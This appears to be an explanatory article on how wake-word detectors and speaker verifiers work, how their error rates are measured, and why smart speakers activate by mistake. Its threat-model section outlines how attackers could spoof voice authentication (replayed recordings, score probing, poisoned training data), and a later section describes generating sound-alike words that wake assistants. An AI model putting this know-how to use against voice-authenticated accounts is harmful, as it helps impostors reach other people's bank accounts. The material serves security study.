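# Keyword Spotting and Speaker Verification: How They Work, How They Are Manipulated and What Assurance Is Possible

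## What the two tasks are and where they are used

Keyword spotting means deciding whether somebody has said one of a few chosen words in a continuous stream of audio. Speaker verification means deciding whether a recording comes from the person the speaker claims to be. Phones and smart speakers run a keyword spotter all day to catch the wake word, the keyword ("Alexa", "Hey Siri") that makes a voice assistant start listening for a command. Some of those devices also use speaker verification to recognise their owner, and banks use it to verify customers who telephone. Barclays Wealth, a private bank, adopted a system in 2013 that verified clients within 30 seconds of ordinary conversation. An earlier system, used from 1996 to 1998, let enrolled residents through the Scobey–Coronach crossing on the border between Canada and the United States at night, when nobody staffed the inspection stations.

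### What goes in and what comes out

A keyword spotter processes the microphone signal continuously. For each short stretch of audio, it outputs a probability for every word on its list, plus one or two more for everything else. *Deep Spoken Keyword Spotting* (López-Espejo, Tan and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with four classes: "right", "left", other speech, and silence or noise. When the audio contains "left", the network in the example assigns that word a probability of 0.8. The device then triggers or stays idle, depending on the probabilities.

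Speech recognition, by contrast, is the task of transcribing everything a person says. López-Espejo and colleagues class keyword spotting as a subproblem of speech recognition. Its main advantage is that it uses less power, so a battery-powered device can run a keyword spotter continuously and leave the full speech recogniser off until it is needed.

Speaker verification needs a new recording and a reference that the system made earlier from the claimed person's voice. Making that reference is called enrolment. The US standards institute NIST, which regularly evaluates the technology, defined the task for 2024 as automatically determining whether a target individual is present in a test segment, given that person's enrolment data. The system produces a single score and then a yes or a no. In its account of how Siri wakes up, Apple distinguishes speaker recognition, which is about who is speaking,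 from speech recognition, which is about what was said.

In speaker identification, unlike verification, the speaker does not claim an identity. The system compares one voice with a list of enrolled people and picks a name. Microsoft's speaker recognition service, scheduled for retirement in September 2025, allowed up to 50 candidates in each request. Some systems perform closed-set identification, which means they must always return somebody from the list, even when the voice belongs to a stranger. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) describes closed-set identification as uniquely vulnerable for that reason. Open-set identification can report that the voice matches nobody on the list.

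Speaker verification can be text-dependent or text-independent. A text-dependent system requires the same passphrase at enrolment and at every later check, and Microsoft's version confirmed the phrase as well as the voice. A text-independent system works with any words the speaker says.

Neither task determines whether the speaker is addressing the machine. *Selective Attention System (SAS)* (2026) treats the wake word as an approximation of intent because, although detectors reach a precision above 99% under controlled conditions, people also say the wake word while talking to each other, and two robots in one room may both respond to it.

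### One request to a home assistant

Suppose someone says "Alexa, add batteries to my shopping list." According to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, the device stores no audio and sends none to the cloud until the wake word. A keyword spotter on the device detects the wake word by matching acoustic patterns. When it does, a light comes on and the device starts streaming audio to the cloud, including a fraction of a second from before the wake word.

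A larger keyword spotter on Amazon's servers then checks the same audio. If it finds no wake word, the server instructs the device to close the stream, according to Amazon's developer documentation, *Enable Wake Word Verification*. López-Espejo and colleagues report that a similar server check in Google's assistant drastically reduced false alarms but slightly increased the number of missed wake words. They also note that the device sends the supposed wake word together with the words after it, so the audio has already left the house by the time the server rejects it.

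The optional speaker check comes next, and products use it differently. On Google's home devices, once a user has switched on Voice Match, a recognised voice gets personal results and Google treats any other voice as a guest. If nobody has switched it on, anyone in the room can get the personal results allowed by the person who set up the device. Apple checks the speaker earlier, so a stranger's "Hey Siri" is not supposed to wake the phone. On an iPhone, a small detector analyses the incoming audio, a larger model re-examines anything that might contain the trigger, and a speaker model then decides whether the owner said it. A further model examines the whole utterance and can still cancel the activation.

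Speech recognition turns the command into text only after that, and the assistant then acts on it. Some of those actions cost money. According to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, voice purchasing is on by default, and the owner can require a confirmation code, which the buyer says out loud.

The keyword spotter controls whether a recording starts and leaves the device. The speaker check, where there is one, controls whose data the assistant will use or whether it wakes at all. Speech recognition and the account's settings then determine what the command does. Amazon's Follow Up Mode, which is on by default with the newer Alexa+, accepts further requests without the wake word, and Amazon acknowledges that Alexa will sometimes mistake a remark to someone else in the room for a request.

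### One call to a bank

Lloyds Bank's *Voice ID* is a typical telephone service. To enrol, a customer calls, proves their identity in the usual way, consents to being recorded and repeats the phrase "My voice is my password" until the bank has at least three strong recordings. On the next call, the customer claims an identity by entering their account details, then says the phrase. The customer gets access if the system accepts their voice. If it doesn't, perhaps because of background noise, the bank asks security questions instead.

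This path has no wake word, and the speaker verifier controls much more than it does in the kitchen, though how much more depends on the bank. In its 2014 disclosure, *Schwab voice ID Service*, Charles Schwab reserved the right to ask for a PIN before higher-risk transactions. Chase's *Security as unique as your voice* describes a passive version, in which the bank builds the voiceprint while the customer talks to an agent about something else, then compares the caller's voice with it on the next call. The agent can still ask questions if the line is noisy or the request calls for them.

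*What is Voice ID?*, from the Irish bank AIB, explains that the system compares a live voice sample with the stored voiceprint and produces a "confidence score". This is a better description than the comparison to a fingerprint that banks often make. Lloyds tells customers that only they will be able to access their account information by voice, which is a stronger claim than the technology supports.

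### From a waveform to a score

A microphone measures air pressure many thousands of times a second, commonly 16,000, and the resulting list of samples is the waveform. Raw waveforms are hard to classify because two utterances of the same word by the same person can look quite different sample by sample. Most speech classifiers therefore start from log-mel features, a table of sound energy by time and frequency. These features are usually computed as follows.

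1. Cut the waveform into short overlapping frames, typically 25 milliseconds long, with a new one starting every 10 milliseconds.
2. Apply a Fourier transform to each frame, which gives the energy at each frequency.
3. Add up the energy within a few dozen frequency bands spaced along the mel scale, which approximates how people perceive pitch. A common formula is m = 2595 · log₁₀(1 + f/700), with f in hertz. A step of 100 Hz is about five times as large on this scale near 200 Hz as it is near 4,000 Hz, so the bands are narrow at the bottom and wide at the top.
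4. Take the logarithm of each band's energy, because people perceive loudness roughly by ratios.

With 40 bands, one second of sound shrinks from 16,000 numbers to 3,920, arranged in a 98-by-40 table. The systems that López-Espejo and colleagues surveyed used between 20 and 128 bands, and the choice made little difference unless the resolution was very poor. The conversion discards information, so different waveforms can produce nearly the same table.

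A neural network turns the table into a score. For a keyword spotter, the score is essentially the probability of the keyword. For a speaker verifier, it is usually the similarity between two embeddings, which are fixed-length lists of numbers that the network computes from the new recording and the enrolled one. The system accepts a recording when the score is above a threshold. A false accept occurs when it accepts a recording it should reject, and a false reject is the opposite error.

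Here are ten made-up calls to a bank, five from the account holder and five from strangers using their natural voices, with the decision on each call at three thresholds.

| Caller | Score | Threshold 0.40 | Threshold 0.55 | Threshold 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account holder | 0.91 | accept | accept | accept |
| Account holder | 0.84 | accept | accept | accept |
| Account holder | 0.78 | accept | accept | accept |
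| Account holder | 0.66 | accept | accept | false reject |
| Stranger | 0.61 | false accept | false accept | reject |
| Account holder | 0.52 | accept | false reject | false reject |
| Stranger | 0.47 | false accept | reject | reject |
| Stranger | 0.35 | reject | reject | reject |
| Stranger | 0.28 | reject | reject | reject |
| Stranger | 0.12 | reject | reject | reject |
| False accept rate | | 2 in 5 | 1 in 5 | 0 in 5 |
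| False reject rate | | 0 in 5 | 1 in 5 | 2 in 5 |

No threshold gets all ten calls right, because one stranger scores higher than the account holder does on one of their own calls. Moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other. At 0.55, both error rates are 20%. This shared value is the equal error rate, a standard one-number summary of a speaker verifier. The same trade-off applies to wake words. *Beyond Activation* (2026) notes that a more sensitive detector misses fewer commands but accepts more background speech.

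The equal error rate is convenient for comparing systems, but a system can operate at a different point, and often should. At Lloyds, a customer who is falsely rejected has to answer a few security questions, while a false accept may give a stranger access to the account. *The VoxCeleb Speaker Recognition Challenge* (2024), a retrospective on a series of public competitions, reports the equal error rate alongside a weighted cost. The competition's settings assign equal costs to the two errors and assume that 5% of trials come from the right person, so the weighted cost is 0.05 times the false reject rate plus 0.95 times the false accept rate. A percentage point of false accepts therefore counts 19 times as much as a percentage point of false rejects.

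López-Espejo and colleagues doubt that the equal error rate is a good measure for wake-word detection. An assistant spends nearly all its time on sound that contains no wake word, and a false accept streams private speech to a server. Even with a false accept rate of 0.1%, a spotter that makes ten decisions a second would produce 36 false activations an hour. Developers therefore tend to set a tolerable number of false alarms per hour and look for the system that misses the fewest wake words at that setting.

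In both tasks, researchers find the equal error rate by adjusting the threshold on recordings whose correct answers they already know. In practice, the threshold has to be set in advance, for example by a bank for callers it has not yet heard. The bank's error rates will match the intended ones only if a given score means the same thing from one microphone or phone line to the next, a property engineers call calibration.

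### When somebody chooses the sound

Both classifiers use sound to determine whether a device may record or act, or whether a person may enter an account. Because anyone can produce sound, both are security components, whether or not their designers thought of them that way.

The error rates above measure accidental errors. Let s(x) be the score of a sound x and τ the threshold. The false accept rate is the probability that s(x) > τ when x is drawn at random from some ordinary population, such as strangers speaking naturally, whom specialists call zero-effort impostors. An attacker chooses x deliberately, and needs only one sound within reach for which s(x) > τ. Such a sound can exist even when the false accept rate is low. At a threshold of 0.70, the made-up system above rejects every stranger, but a stranger who plays back a good recording of the account holder might score 0.80, about the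 same as the account holder.

A classifier can perform its task exactly as defined and still let the wrong person in, because the task does not include checking whether that person is entitled to do what they are trying to do. A burglar who shouts "Alexa" through a window has said the wake word, so detecting it is not an error. Microsoft stated that its speaker recognition interfaces were not intended to tell a live person from an imitation or a recording.

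What an attacker can achieve depends on what they know and control. Kamel and colleagues sort attacks along these lines, and the main possibilities are:

- The model itself. With the network's parameters in hand (the "white-box" case), an attacker can calculate how each small change to a sound would move the score. Kamel and colleagues regard this as an upper bound on what attacks can do; it mostly arises in academic research, with insiders, or where a developer has published the model.
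- The scores. In the "grey-box" case the attacker cannot look inside but sees a number for each attempt, and can alter the sound and check whether the number went up.
- Only the decision. This "black-box" case is closest to a real bank line. It leaves the attacker with recorded or synthetic speech, or with sounds prepared on a substitute model in the hope that they also work on the target.
- A loudspeaker near the microphone. In an over-the-air attack the room's echoes, its noise and the equipment all distort the sound on its way.
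- A phone line, a file upload or a programming interface. Kamel and colleagues call this "over the line". It avoids the room and gives the attacker much closer control of the signal.
- The training data. Somebody who can slip bad examples in before the developer trains the model may plant a weakness that ordinary tests miss, though this usually takes an insider or a compromised data source.

Two other factors are recordings of the victim's voice, which anyone impersonating a particular person needs, and the number of tries the attacker gets. An attacker on a bank's phone line may have plenty of recordings but perhaps only a handful of calls before somebody notices. An attacker interested in a smart speaker can buy the same model and practise at home for as long as they like.

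## How a keyword spotter decides that it heard the word

A keyword spotter classifies a short stretch of audio many times a second, then turns the resulting probabilities into a single trigger at the right moment. *Towards Data-Efficient Modeling for Wake Word Spotting* (Gao, Mishchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes a compact version built by Amazon's Alexa team. Every 10 milliseconds, it computes the log-energy of the current frame in 20 frequency bands and combines it with the values from the previous 20 frames and the next 10. This window covers about a third of a second and holds 620 numbers. A neural network with three layers of 400 units converts them into two probabilities, one for the wake word and one for everything else. Because the window includes 10 future frames, each result arrives a tenth of a second late.

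### From probabilities to a trigger

López-Espejo and colleagues explain why a keyword spotter works badly if it triggers whenever the wake word is the most probable class. If the windows overlap, several of them contain the same spoken word, and the device triggers more than once. If they do not overlap, the word may straddle two windows, neither of which contains enough of it. The probabilities are also noisy, so a door slam can raise one of them for a single frame.

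Chen, Parada and Heigold, three researchers at Google, published the solution that most later systems started from in 2014. Their network gave a probability to each part of the phrase, such as "okay" and "Google", and to everything else. First they averaged each probability over the last w frames:

p̄ₙ(t) = [pₙ(t − w + 1) + … + pₙ(t)] / w

Here pₙ(t) is the network's probability for part n of the phrase at frame t. With w = 30, if a noise raises the probability of "Google" to 0.9 for one frame and leaves it near zero in the others, the average is only about 0.03.

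The second step combines the parts. Let Mₙ be the highest value that p̄ₙ reached within a longer window, long enough to hold the whole phrase. For a phrase of N parts, the confidence is the geometric mean of these peaks:

C(t) = (M₁ × M₂ × … × M_N)^(1/N)

The device triggers when C(t) exceeds the threshold. If someone says the whole phrase and the peaks for "okay" and "Google" are 0.9 and 0.8, the confidence is √(0.9 × 0.8), or about 0.85. If someone says only "okay" and the peak for "Google" stays at 0.03, the confidence is √(0.9 × 0.03), or about 0.16. An ordinary average would give 0.47 in the second case, which is much too high for half a phrase.

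This formula ignores order, so "Google okay" scores as well as "okay Google". Prabhavalkar and colleagues later required the parts to peak in the right order, which reduced false accepts. Many systems do not trigger again for a short time after a detection. The Alexa spotter averages over roughly the length of the wake word, applies a threshold and then looks for the peak, which also shows where the word began and ended.

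Apple chose a different method for the "Hey Siri" detector that it described in 2017. Its network classifies about 0.2 seconds of audio at a time into some 20 speech sounds, including the beginning, middle and end of each sound in the phrase. The detector then adds up evidence along the phrase:

F(i, t) = max{ s(i) + F(i, t − 1), m(i − 1) + F(i − 1, t − 1) } + q(i, t)

F(i, t) is the best total score for having reached position i in the phrase by frame t, and q(i, t) is the logarithm of the network's score for the sound at that position. At each frame, the speaker has either stayed on the same sound, with a penalty of s(i), or moved on from the previous one, with a penalty of m(i − 1). Apple derived both penalties from how long each sound lasted in its training data. The score at the last position peaks just after somebody finishes the phrase. The right sounds in the wrong order get a low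 score because the calculation only allows staying at a position or advancing to the next.

Apple's detector also lowers its threshold for a few seconds after a near miss, when a score falls just short of the normal threshold but clears a lower one. The near miss does not wake Siri, but a user who then repeats the phrase in the same tone of voice usually succeeds. The phone spends little time in this more sensitive state, so the number of false accepts rises only slightly.

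### What replaced the 2014 network

Later designs have changed the network more than the averaging and thresholding. Chen, Parada and Heigold used a feed-forward network, in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. Many later designs are convolutional, which means they slide small filters across the table of sound energies, so a filter can detect a pattern it has learned whenever the pattern occurs. Others use recurrent networks, which carry information from frame to frame, or attention, which learns which moments to weight most heavily. Garai and Samui (2025), in *Advances in Small-Footprint Keyword Spotting*, counted convolutional networks in 43.9% of the literature they surveyed, and transformers, which rely on attention, in 12.2%.

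López-Espejo and colleagues collected published results for 25 designs. These six show the range of results, all measured on the first version of Speech Commands, a public set of recordings.

| Network | Parameters | Multiplications | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain feed-forward | 447,000 | not reported | 91.2% |
| Time-delay network with shared attention weights | 12,000 | 403,000 | 95.8% |
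| Convolutional, res15 | 238,000 | 894 million | 95.8% |
| Convolutional, TENet12 | 100,000 | 2.9 million | 96.6% |
| Transformer, KWT-3 | 5.3 million | not reported | 97.5% |
| Convolutional, BC-ResNet-8 | 321,000 | 89.1 million | 98.0% |

The models in the second and third rows are equally accurate, but res15 needs about 2,200 times as many multiplications. A convolutional network applies each filter at many positions, so it can take up little memory and still need a lot of computation. The number of multiplications is a better guide than memory size to how fast the network drains a battery.

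### Why a good score on Speech Commands says little about daily use

Speech Commands is the field's usual benchmark. Its second version contains 105,829 recordings, each at most one second long, of 35 words spoken by 2,618 people (Warden, *Speech Commands*, 2018). Volunteers recorded most of them on their own phones and laptops. The standard test uses ten command words, such as "yes" and "stop", plus one class for other words and one for silence. All twelve classes are equally common, so silence makes up only a twelfth of the test, though it makes up nearly all the audio in a kitchen at night.

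Warden tested a baseline network on separate clips and on a ten-minute continuous stream. It labeled 88.2% of the clips correctly. In the stream, it labeled only 46.0% of the words correctly, gave another 3.0% the wrong label, and missed the rest. A stream does not mark where each word begins. The network also detected nothing in stretches without speech, so a stricter trigger rule may account for part of the gap.

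The larger problem is the number of decisions. A spotter that makes ten a second makes 864,000 a day. To wake falsely only once a day, it can make an error on only about 1.2 decisions in a million. The best network in López-Espejo and colleagues' comparison reached 98.7% accuracy on the second version of Speech Commands, an error rate of 1.3%, which is about 11,000 times higher. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because the benchmark counts every kind of mistake and because one confusing sound can cause errors in several overlapping windows but wake the device only once. Even so, a test on a few thousand clips is too small to measure an error rate near one in a million.

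*Toward Elastic Speech Inference* (2026) uses both kinds of test. For clips, the threshold may accept up to 1% of the wrong words. For a continuous stream, with a 1.5-second window that moves every 0.1 seconds, the limit is half a false accept an hour. The stream limit is about 720 times as strict if each window counts separately.

Accuracy can even fail to distinguish a working spotter from a useless one. López-Espejo and colleagues give an example with ten words, two of which are keywords. A system that catches one keyword and triggers wrongly once is 80% accurate, and so is a system that never triggers.

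In *Howl*, Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained a network with 111,000 parameters that scored 97.8% on Speech Commands. They then trained the same design to detect "hey, Firefox" for a voice feature in the Firefox browser. At a setting that gave five false accepts per hour of speech, it missed 16% of the wake phrases. The test was harder than daily use in one respect, because many of the negative recordings contained the word "Firefox", and these caused at least 90% of the false accepts. The test was also small, with 54 recordings of the wake phrase. An earlier system from the same group, trained only to classify commands, had raised too many false alarms to serve as a wake-word detector, which the group attributed to the shortage of other speech in Speech Commands.

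Speech Commands is still a reasonable way to choose between two designs. López-Espejo and colleagues found in their own experiments that networks with higher clip accuracy also tended to do better on more realistic, unbalanced streams. However, the benchmark is a poor predictor of how often either design will activate by mistake.

Measuring a low false accept rate directly takes a lot of audio. Apple tests on thousands of hours of podcasts and other speech to estimate rates as low as one false accept a week. At that rate, 1,680 hours of audio would contain ten false accepts on average. Three hours with no false accepts would rule out only rates above about one an hour, at 95% confidence.

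False rejects are also hard to count because a phone keeps no recording of the attempts it missed. Apple estimates them from activations that barely passed the threshold and from near misses on phones carried by its own development staff. Gao and colleagues tested on more than 300 hours of audio from real devices but withheld the absolute false-accept figures as confidential, so outsiders can compare the models with each other but cannot tell how often any of them activated by mistake.

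### Memory, power and the cascade

A bigger network would make fewer mistakes, but the spotter has to run all day. On a phone, the battery limits how big the network can be. Devices that plug into the wall must limit heat, as Warden points out. The iPhone 6 supported "Hey Siri" only while it was charging, according to Apple. From the 6S onwards, a small low-power processor handled the microphone signal, and the restriction disappeared.

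Memory is also limited, and Garai and Samui put the storage of typical small devices at under 2 megabytes. Engineers therefore shrink the network. The Alexa team put a narrow layer of 87 units before each wide one, which works out at about 229,000 weights instead of the 569,000 or so that full connections would need. Another method, quantisation, stores each weight with fewer bits. Garai and Samui converted their weights to 8-bit integers, which made their models up to 69% smaller while maintaining accuracy. Apple has since used 4 bits per weight in its always-on detector. At that size, the Alexa network's 229,000 weights would take up about 115 kilobytes.

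*Lessons Learned from Developing a Privacy-Preserving Multimodal Wearable for Local Voice-and-Vision Inference* (2025) describes a prototype ear-worn device with a wake-word detector that can run on a microcontroller at 80 MHz, a third of the chip's maximum speed. The detector examines one second of audio every half second and takes about 370 milliseconds to respond. Its validation accuracy was 73.9%.

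Manufacturers get around the limits with a cascade, in which a small detector runs first and larger ones check what it picks out. "Hey Siri" and Alexa both use one. In the first iPhones with an always-on processor, Apple's first network had five layers of 32 units. When its score passed a threshold, it woke the main processor, which analysed the same audio with five layers of 192 units. The larger network had 36 times as many connections between its hidden layers, but it ran only on the few seconds that the small one had picked out. If the audio passed all the phone's checks, it went to Apple's server, where the full speech recogniser could still cancel the activation if it recognised, for instance, "Hey Seriously".

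Newer Apple devices with enough computing power do all of this themselves. The first-stage detector keeps recent audio in a short buffer and discards whatever does not resemble the trigger. The second stage is a conformer, a network that combines convolution with attention and processes the whole candidate segment at once. The Apple Watch described in 2017 had too small a battery for two stages, so it used one network of intermediate size and ran it only after the wearer raised a wrist.

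Later stages can't recover a wake word that the first stage misses, so engineers set the first stage's threshold low and leave the later stages to reject the many false alarms that result. Suppose the first stage produces 10 false accepts an hour, or 240 a day. If the second stage passes 1% of them, 2.4 a day remain, and a third stage that passes a quarter of those reduces the total to 0.6. Each stage also rejects some genuine wake words. If the first stage passes 98% of them and the second passes 97% of those, the two stages together accept about 95%.

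The 1% in this calculation must be measured on sounds that the first stage wrongly accepted. A second network that rejects 99.99% of ordinary household noise may reject "seriously" much less reliably, because the word resembles the trigger for both networks. Multiplying two error rates measured separately on ordinary audio would therefore overstate the cascade's accuracy.

### Keywords that users choose

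A manufacturer can spend months preparing a detector for one phrase. For US English, Apple specified two pronunciations of "Siri", one with the first vowel of "serious" and one with the first vowel of "Syria", and had native speakers record the phrase in kitchens, cars, bedrooms and restaurants. Gao and colleagues compared their models with a production model trained on 375 hours of transcribed speech from real devices. They also searched a large collection of recordings for words that differ from the wake word by one or two speech sounds, and trained the network to reject them.

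They wanted to find out how much of this work they could avoid when "Amazon" was the new wake word. They started with about 10 hours of clean recordings made close to a microphone. A model trained on these recordings with artificial echoes and noise added had up to nine times as many false accepts as the production model when both were set to miss 5% of wake words. Adding automatically transcribed recordings to the training data reduced this to about twice as many. The new model matched the production one only after people had transcribed another 50,000 utterances.

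A user who invents a wake word provides none of this. One solution is to record the user saying the word a few times and compare incoming audio with those recordings. This resembles speaker enrolment, except that the comparison is meant to match the word regardless of the voice. Segal-Feldman, Bradlow and colleagues (2025), in *Keyword Spotting with Hyper-Matched Filters for Small Footprint Devices*, note that such systems are very sensitive to changes in recording conditions. A word enrolled in a quiet bedroom may not match the same word spoken in a car.

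The researchers' own system, HyperSpotter, needs only a keyword's spelling. One network converts the letters into 1,024 weights for a filter, which a second network uses to detect the word in audio. Adding a word requires no retraining. The first network can run elsewhere, so the device needs to store only the filter and the rest of the detector. To help the system tell keywords from similar words, the researchers trained it on artificial near misses, such as a keyword with one letter changed.

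The smallest HyperSpotter has 4.2 million parameters and, in some tests, performed about as well as a model with 10 million. It is still 13 times the size of BC-ResNet-8, which recognises a fixed list of words. At one byte per parameter it would need 4.2 megabytes, which a phone can easily store but which is more than twice the storage of the small devices that Garai and Samui describe. *Toward Elastic Speech Inference* avoids training by extracting wake words from an existing speech recogniser. Its speed measurements come from eight cores of a server processor, so they do not show that the method could run all day on a battery.

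### Speech meant for the device

Apple's final check, on the whole utterance, exists partly to catch remarks such as "I asked Siri yesterday". It uses three kinds of evidence.

One model examines the speech recogniser's uncertainty. The recogniser keeps several possible transcriptions as it works. A clear request such as "Siri, what time is it?" leaves few plausible ones, whereas background chatter leaves many. Apple does not rely on the single best transcription because the recogniser sometimes "hallucinates" the trigger phrase in audio that doesn't contain it. A second model uses only the sound, including intonation and the level of background noise, so its errors are less likely to coincide with the recogniser's. The third uses the text to detect sentences that mention Siri without addressing it.

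The same kind of judgement could replace the wake word. *Selective Attention System (SAS)* describes a classifier that decides, before speech recognition begins, whether speech is addressed to the device. It can work with or without a wake word. The paper assumes that a smart speaker in a home picks up about 100 segments of speech an hour, of which about 8% are meant for the device.

Those proportions make the task hard. Suppose a classifier is right about 95% of the requests and 95% of the other remarks. In an hour it would accept 7.6 of the 8 requests and 4.6 of the 92 remarks meant for somebody else, so more than a third of what it accepted would be private conversation. Over 16 waking hours it would make about 74 false accepts. Keeping them to one a day would require an error rate of about 0.07% on the other remarks. This is far less strict than 1.2 in a million, because the classifier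 makes one decision per segment instead of ten a second. But every segment is real speech, the other remarks often come from the same people in the same room as the requests, and no distinctive phrase separates the two.

The financial case for filtering is easier to make. At one cent per language model call, processing all 100 segments would cost a dollar an hour, while processing only the requests would cost eight cents. *Selective Attention System (SAS)* acknowledges that almost any reasonably precise filter would achieve similar savings, since most speech in a home is not meant for the device. A filter can therefore save this money and still send dozens of private remarks a day to a server.

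## Unwanted activation of voice assistants

Two research groups have played days of recorded speech to shop-bought smart speakers to measure how often the devices activate when nobody has said the wake word. *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (Schönherr, Golla and colleagues, 2020) tested 11 devices from eight manufacturers in a soundproof chamber. A loudspeaker about a metre away played 13 days of television series, newscasts, people reading aloud and dinner-party conversation. A light sensor taped over each device's indicator light registered every activation.

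The researchers played everything twice. They then replayed each suspicious passage ten times and kept it only if it activated the speaker again. Two people checked that nobody had said the wake word or a relative of it, such as "Alexander". These are the results for the speakers set to English:

| Wake word | Passages that activated the speaker | One for every |
|---|---|---|
| Cortana / Hey Cortana | 198 | 1.6 hours |
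| Alexa | 100 | 3.1 hours |
| Computer | 80 | 3.9 hours |
| Amazon | 67 | 4.7 hours |
| Echo | 43 | 7.3 hours |
| OK Google / Hey Google | 23 | 14 hours |
| Hey Siri | 9 | 35 hours |

At these rates, a household that watches four hours of television a day would play about nine sounds a week that could wake an "Alexa" speaker, though not every one would do so each time. On the Amazon and Google speakers, about three quarters of the passages activated the speaker in at least four of the ten replays. Almost all of the passages were speech. The only exceptions were a ringing phone and a car horn, both in television series. Six hours of assorted noise activated nothing.

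Microsoft's server accepted only 8 of Cortana's 197 false activations (excluding the dinner parties), whereas for other wake words the server typically accepted about half. A manufacturer can therefore compensate for an error-prone detector on the device with a strict one on the server, but the device still has to upload audio. An Echo sent at least one to two seconds of audio before Amazon's server stopped it. When the server also accepted the false activation, the upload could easily last ten seconds or more.

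In *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) played 134 hours of 12 Netflix shows, with more than a million words of dialogue, to seven speakers while a camera watched the indicator lights. They ran the test twice in the United States and twice in Britain. In the American tests, Microsoft's Cortana speaker had the most false activations, with 54 different ones, followed by a second-generation Echo Dot set to the wake word "Echo" with 53 and Apple's HomePod with 51. That is about 0.4 an hour each. The paper's most quoted figure, 0.95 an hour, is for the Echo Dot during *Riverdale* alone. The press reported up to 19 a day in February 2020, but that figure came from preliminary findings, which Dubois and colleagues have since replaced.

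The two studies found very different rates for Apple's HomePod, which activated about 13 times as often in the Netflix test as in the soundproof chamber. This is probably partly because the researchers counted differently. Schönherr and colleagues discarded any sound that did not activate the speaker again on replay, while Dubois and colleagues kept activations that happened only once, and found that most appeared in fewer than a quarter of their runs. Counting one-time activations is closer to what a household experiences, because a conversation happens only once, but requiring a repeat is better for finding sounds that a detector reliably gets wrong.

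Most false activations were short. On the HomePod, half lasted at least four seconds and a tenth lasted at least ten. The shows averaged 131 words a minute, so ten seconds holds about 22 words. For the Amazon and Google speakers, between 96.4% and 99.3% of activations appeared in both the camera's list and the list of recordings in the owner's account. Amazon's list includes activations that its server rejected, with the label "Audio was not intended for Alexa". A rejection on the server ends the stream, but a recording may still exist.

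### Why "a lesson" wakes Alexa

Voice assistants activate by mistake partly because manufacturers program them "in a somewhat forgiving manner" so that they understand their users, said Dorothea Kolossa, one of Schönherr's co-authors, in a statement reported in *Wake Words* (Voicebot, 2020). Her group took apart the software of a first-generation Echo and found that its detector gives each sound a score between 0 and 1 and normally activates above 0.57. While the Echo is playing music or is in a call, the threshold drops to 0.43, presumably because its own sound partly drowns out the user. The Echo treats scores between 0.1 and the threshold as near misses and uploads nothing for them.

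To find out which sounds score highly, Schönherr and colleagues had ten synthetic voices read 50,000 English words to the speakers. They then fitted a formula for the distance between a wake word and any other phrase:

L = (s·S + d·D + i·I) / N

N is the number of speech sounds in the wake word. S is the number of sounds that the other phrase replaces, D the number it leaves out and I the number it adds. The best weights were s = 1.46, d = 1.30 and i = 0.24. The full version also gives each sound its own weight, since some sounds are easier to confuse than others.

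"Alexa" has six sounds. "A lesson", one of the phrases that activated the assistant, leaves out the "k" and adds an "n". With average weights of 1.30 for a missing sound and 0.24 for an added one, its distance from "Alexa" is (1.30 + 0.24)/6, or about 0.26. Two replaced sounds would give 0.49, and two added sounds only 0.08. So extra sounds hardly matter as long as most of the right ones occur in the right order. This fits detectors like Apple's, which add up evidence along the phrase. A missing sound reduces that evidence, while an extra one adds only a small penalty for waiting.

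The formula predicts quite well which words will activate the speaker. Of the 100 words it ranked closest to "Computer", 32 activated the speaker, compared with 17 when every kind of difference had the same weight. For "Alexa", the numbers were 24 and 9. In transcripts of real dinner parties, the formula found "my cereal" as a match for "Hey Siri" and "fresh parmesan" as a match for "Amazon".

A wake word is safer if it sounds unlike common speech, and length alone does not ensure this. In this test, "Hey Cortana" had fewer sound-alikes than "Cortana", 38 against 45, but the much shorter "Echo" had only 23. How distinct a phrase is also depends on the language. In Mandarin, *dàgē* ("big brother") often triggered "Echo". In German, *am Sonntag* ("on Sunday"), which is common in weather forecasts, resembles "Amazon". Adding a second word is still a simple way to make a wake word more distinct,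 and Schönherr and colleagues recommend it.

Resemblance to the wake word does not explain every activation. The researchers fitted their formula only to the 255 of their 826 triggers that it could describe well. *LeakyPick* (2020) found 89 words that reliably activated an Echo Dot, 52 of which differed from "Alexa" by three or more symbols in a phonetic spelling. Dubois and colleagues often could not reproduce an activation by reading the subtitles aloud, so the actor's voice, the background music and the room must also have contributed. Foreign, slurred or heavily accented speech caused more false activations, and *Narcos*, much of it in Spanish, caused the most per word of dialogue.

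### What retraining can fix

In the 2021 FakeWake study, Yanjiao Chen and colleagues used a program to generate words that wake voice assistants by mistake, rather than only searching recordings for them. The program produced 965 of these "fuzzy words" across eight popular English and Chinese smart speakers. The researchers also trained a decision tree, a model whose decisions people can trace, to show which phonetic features led detectors to accept the words. Detectors that they strengthened against the fuzzy words resisted them and also performed better on the original training data.

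That is encouraging, since making a detector stricter usually makes it miss more wake words. The likely reason is that ordinary training data contains few close sound-alikes, so the detector never has to learn the whole word. But a detector that has learned to reject 965 words may still accept others. When *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (2023) repeated this kind of search, the best fake words woke Alexa, Google's assistant and Siri every time, and Samsung's Bixby 70% of the time. A person might also have confused these fakes with the real wake words. Accepting such close sound-alikes is less of a flaw in the detector, and it would be hard to reject them without also rejecting people who pronounce the wake word a little differently.

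*Normalise or condition?* (2026) describes a keyword spotter for drones and measures its false triggers on two hours of real recordings made beside a running drone. Adding everyday noises and overlapping words to the training data cut one network's false triggers from 119 to 51 an hour during speech and from 29 to 13 an hour during other sounds, but lowered accuracy on single clips by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points. The absolute rates are a poor guide to how a kitchen speaker would perform, because the network had to recognise several ordinary command words in rotor noise, and some of the speech contained those words. The paper concludes that a wake word would help more than further work on the audio processing.

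Another recent system, which Sowański and Leszczyński (2026) describe in *Training Intelligent Voice Assistant Wakeup with Controllable Synthetic Conversations*, detects a wake word and then decides whether later speech is a command or a remark to somebody else. They trained and tested it on synthetic conversations, so its error rate in a real home could be quite different. Current figures for real homes are hard to find. *Reject or Not?* (2025) reports 1.8 to 3.4 incidents a day for the three leading brands, but attributes this only to unnamed surveys. It also calls the incidents "false-rejection", although its examples include television noise that sets off commands. Manufacturers have updated their detectors since the 2020 measurements, but the researchers did at least explain how they got those numbers.

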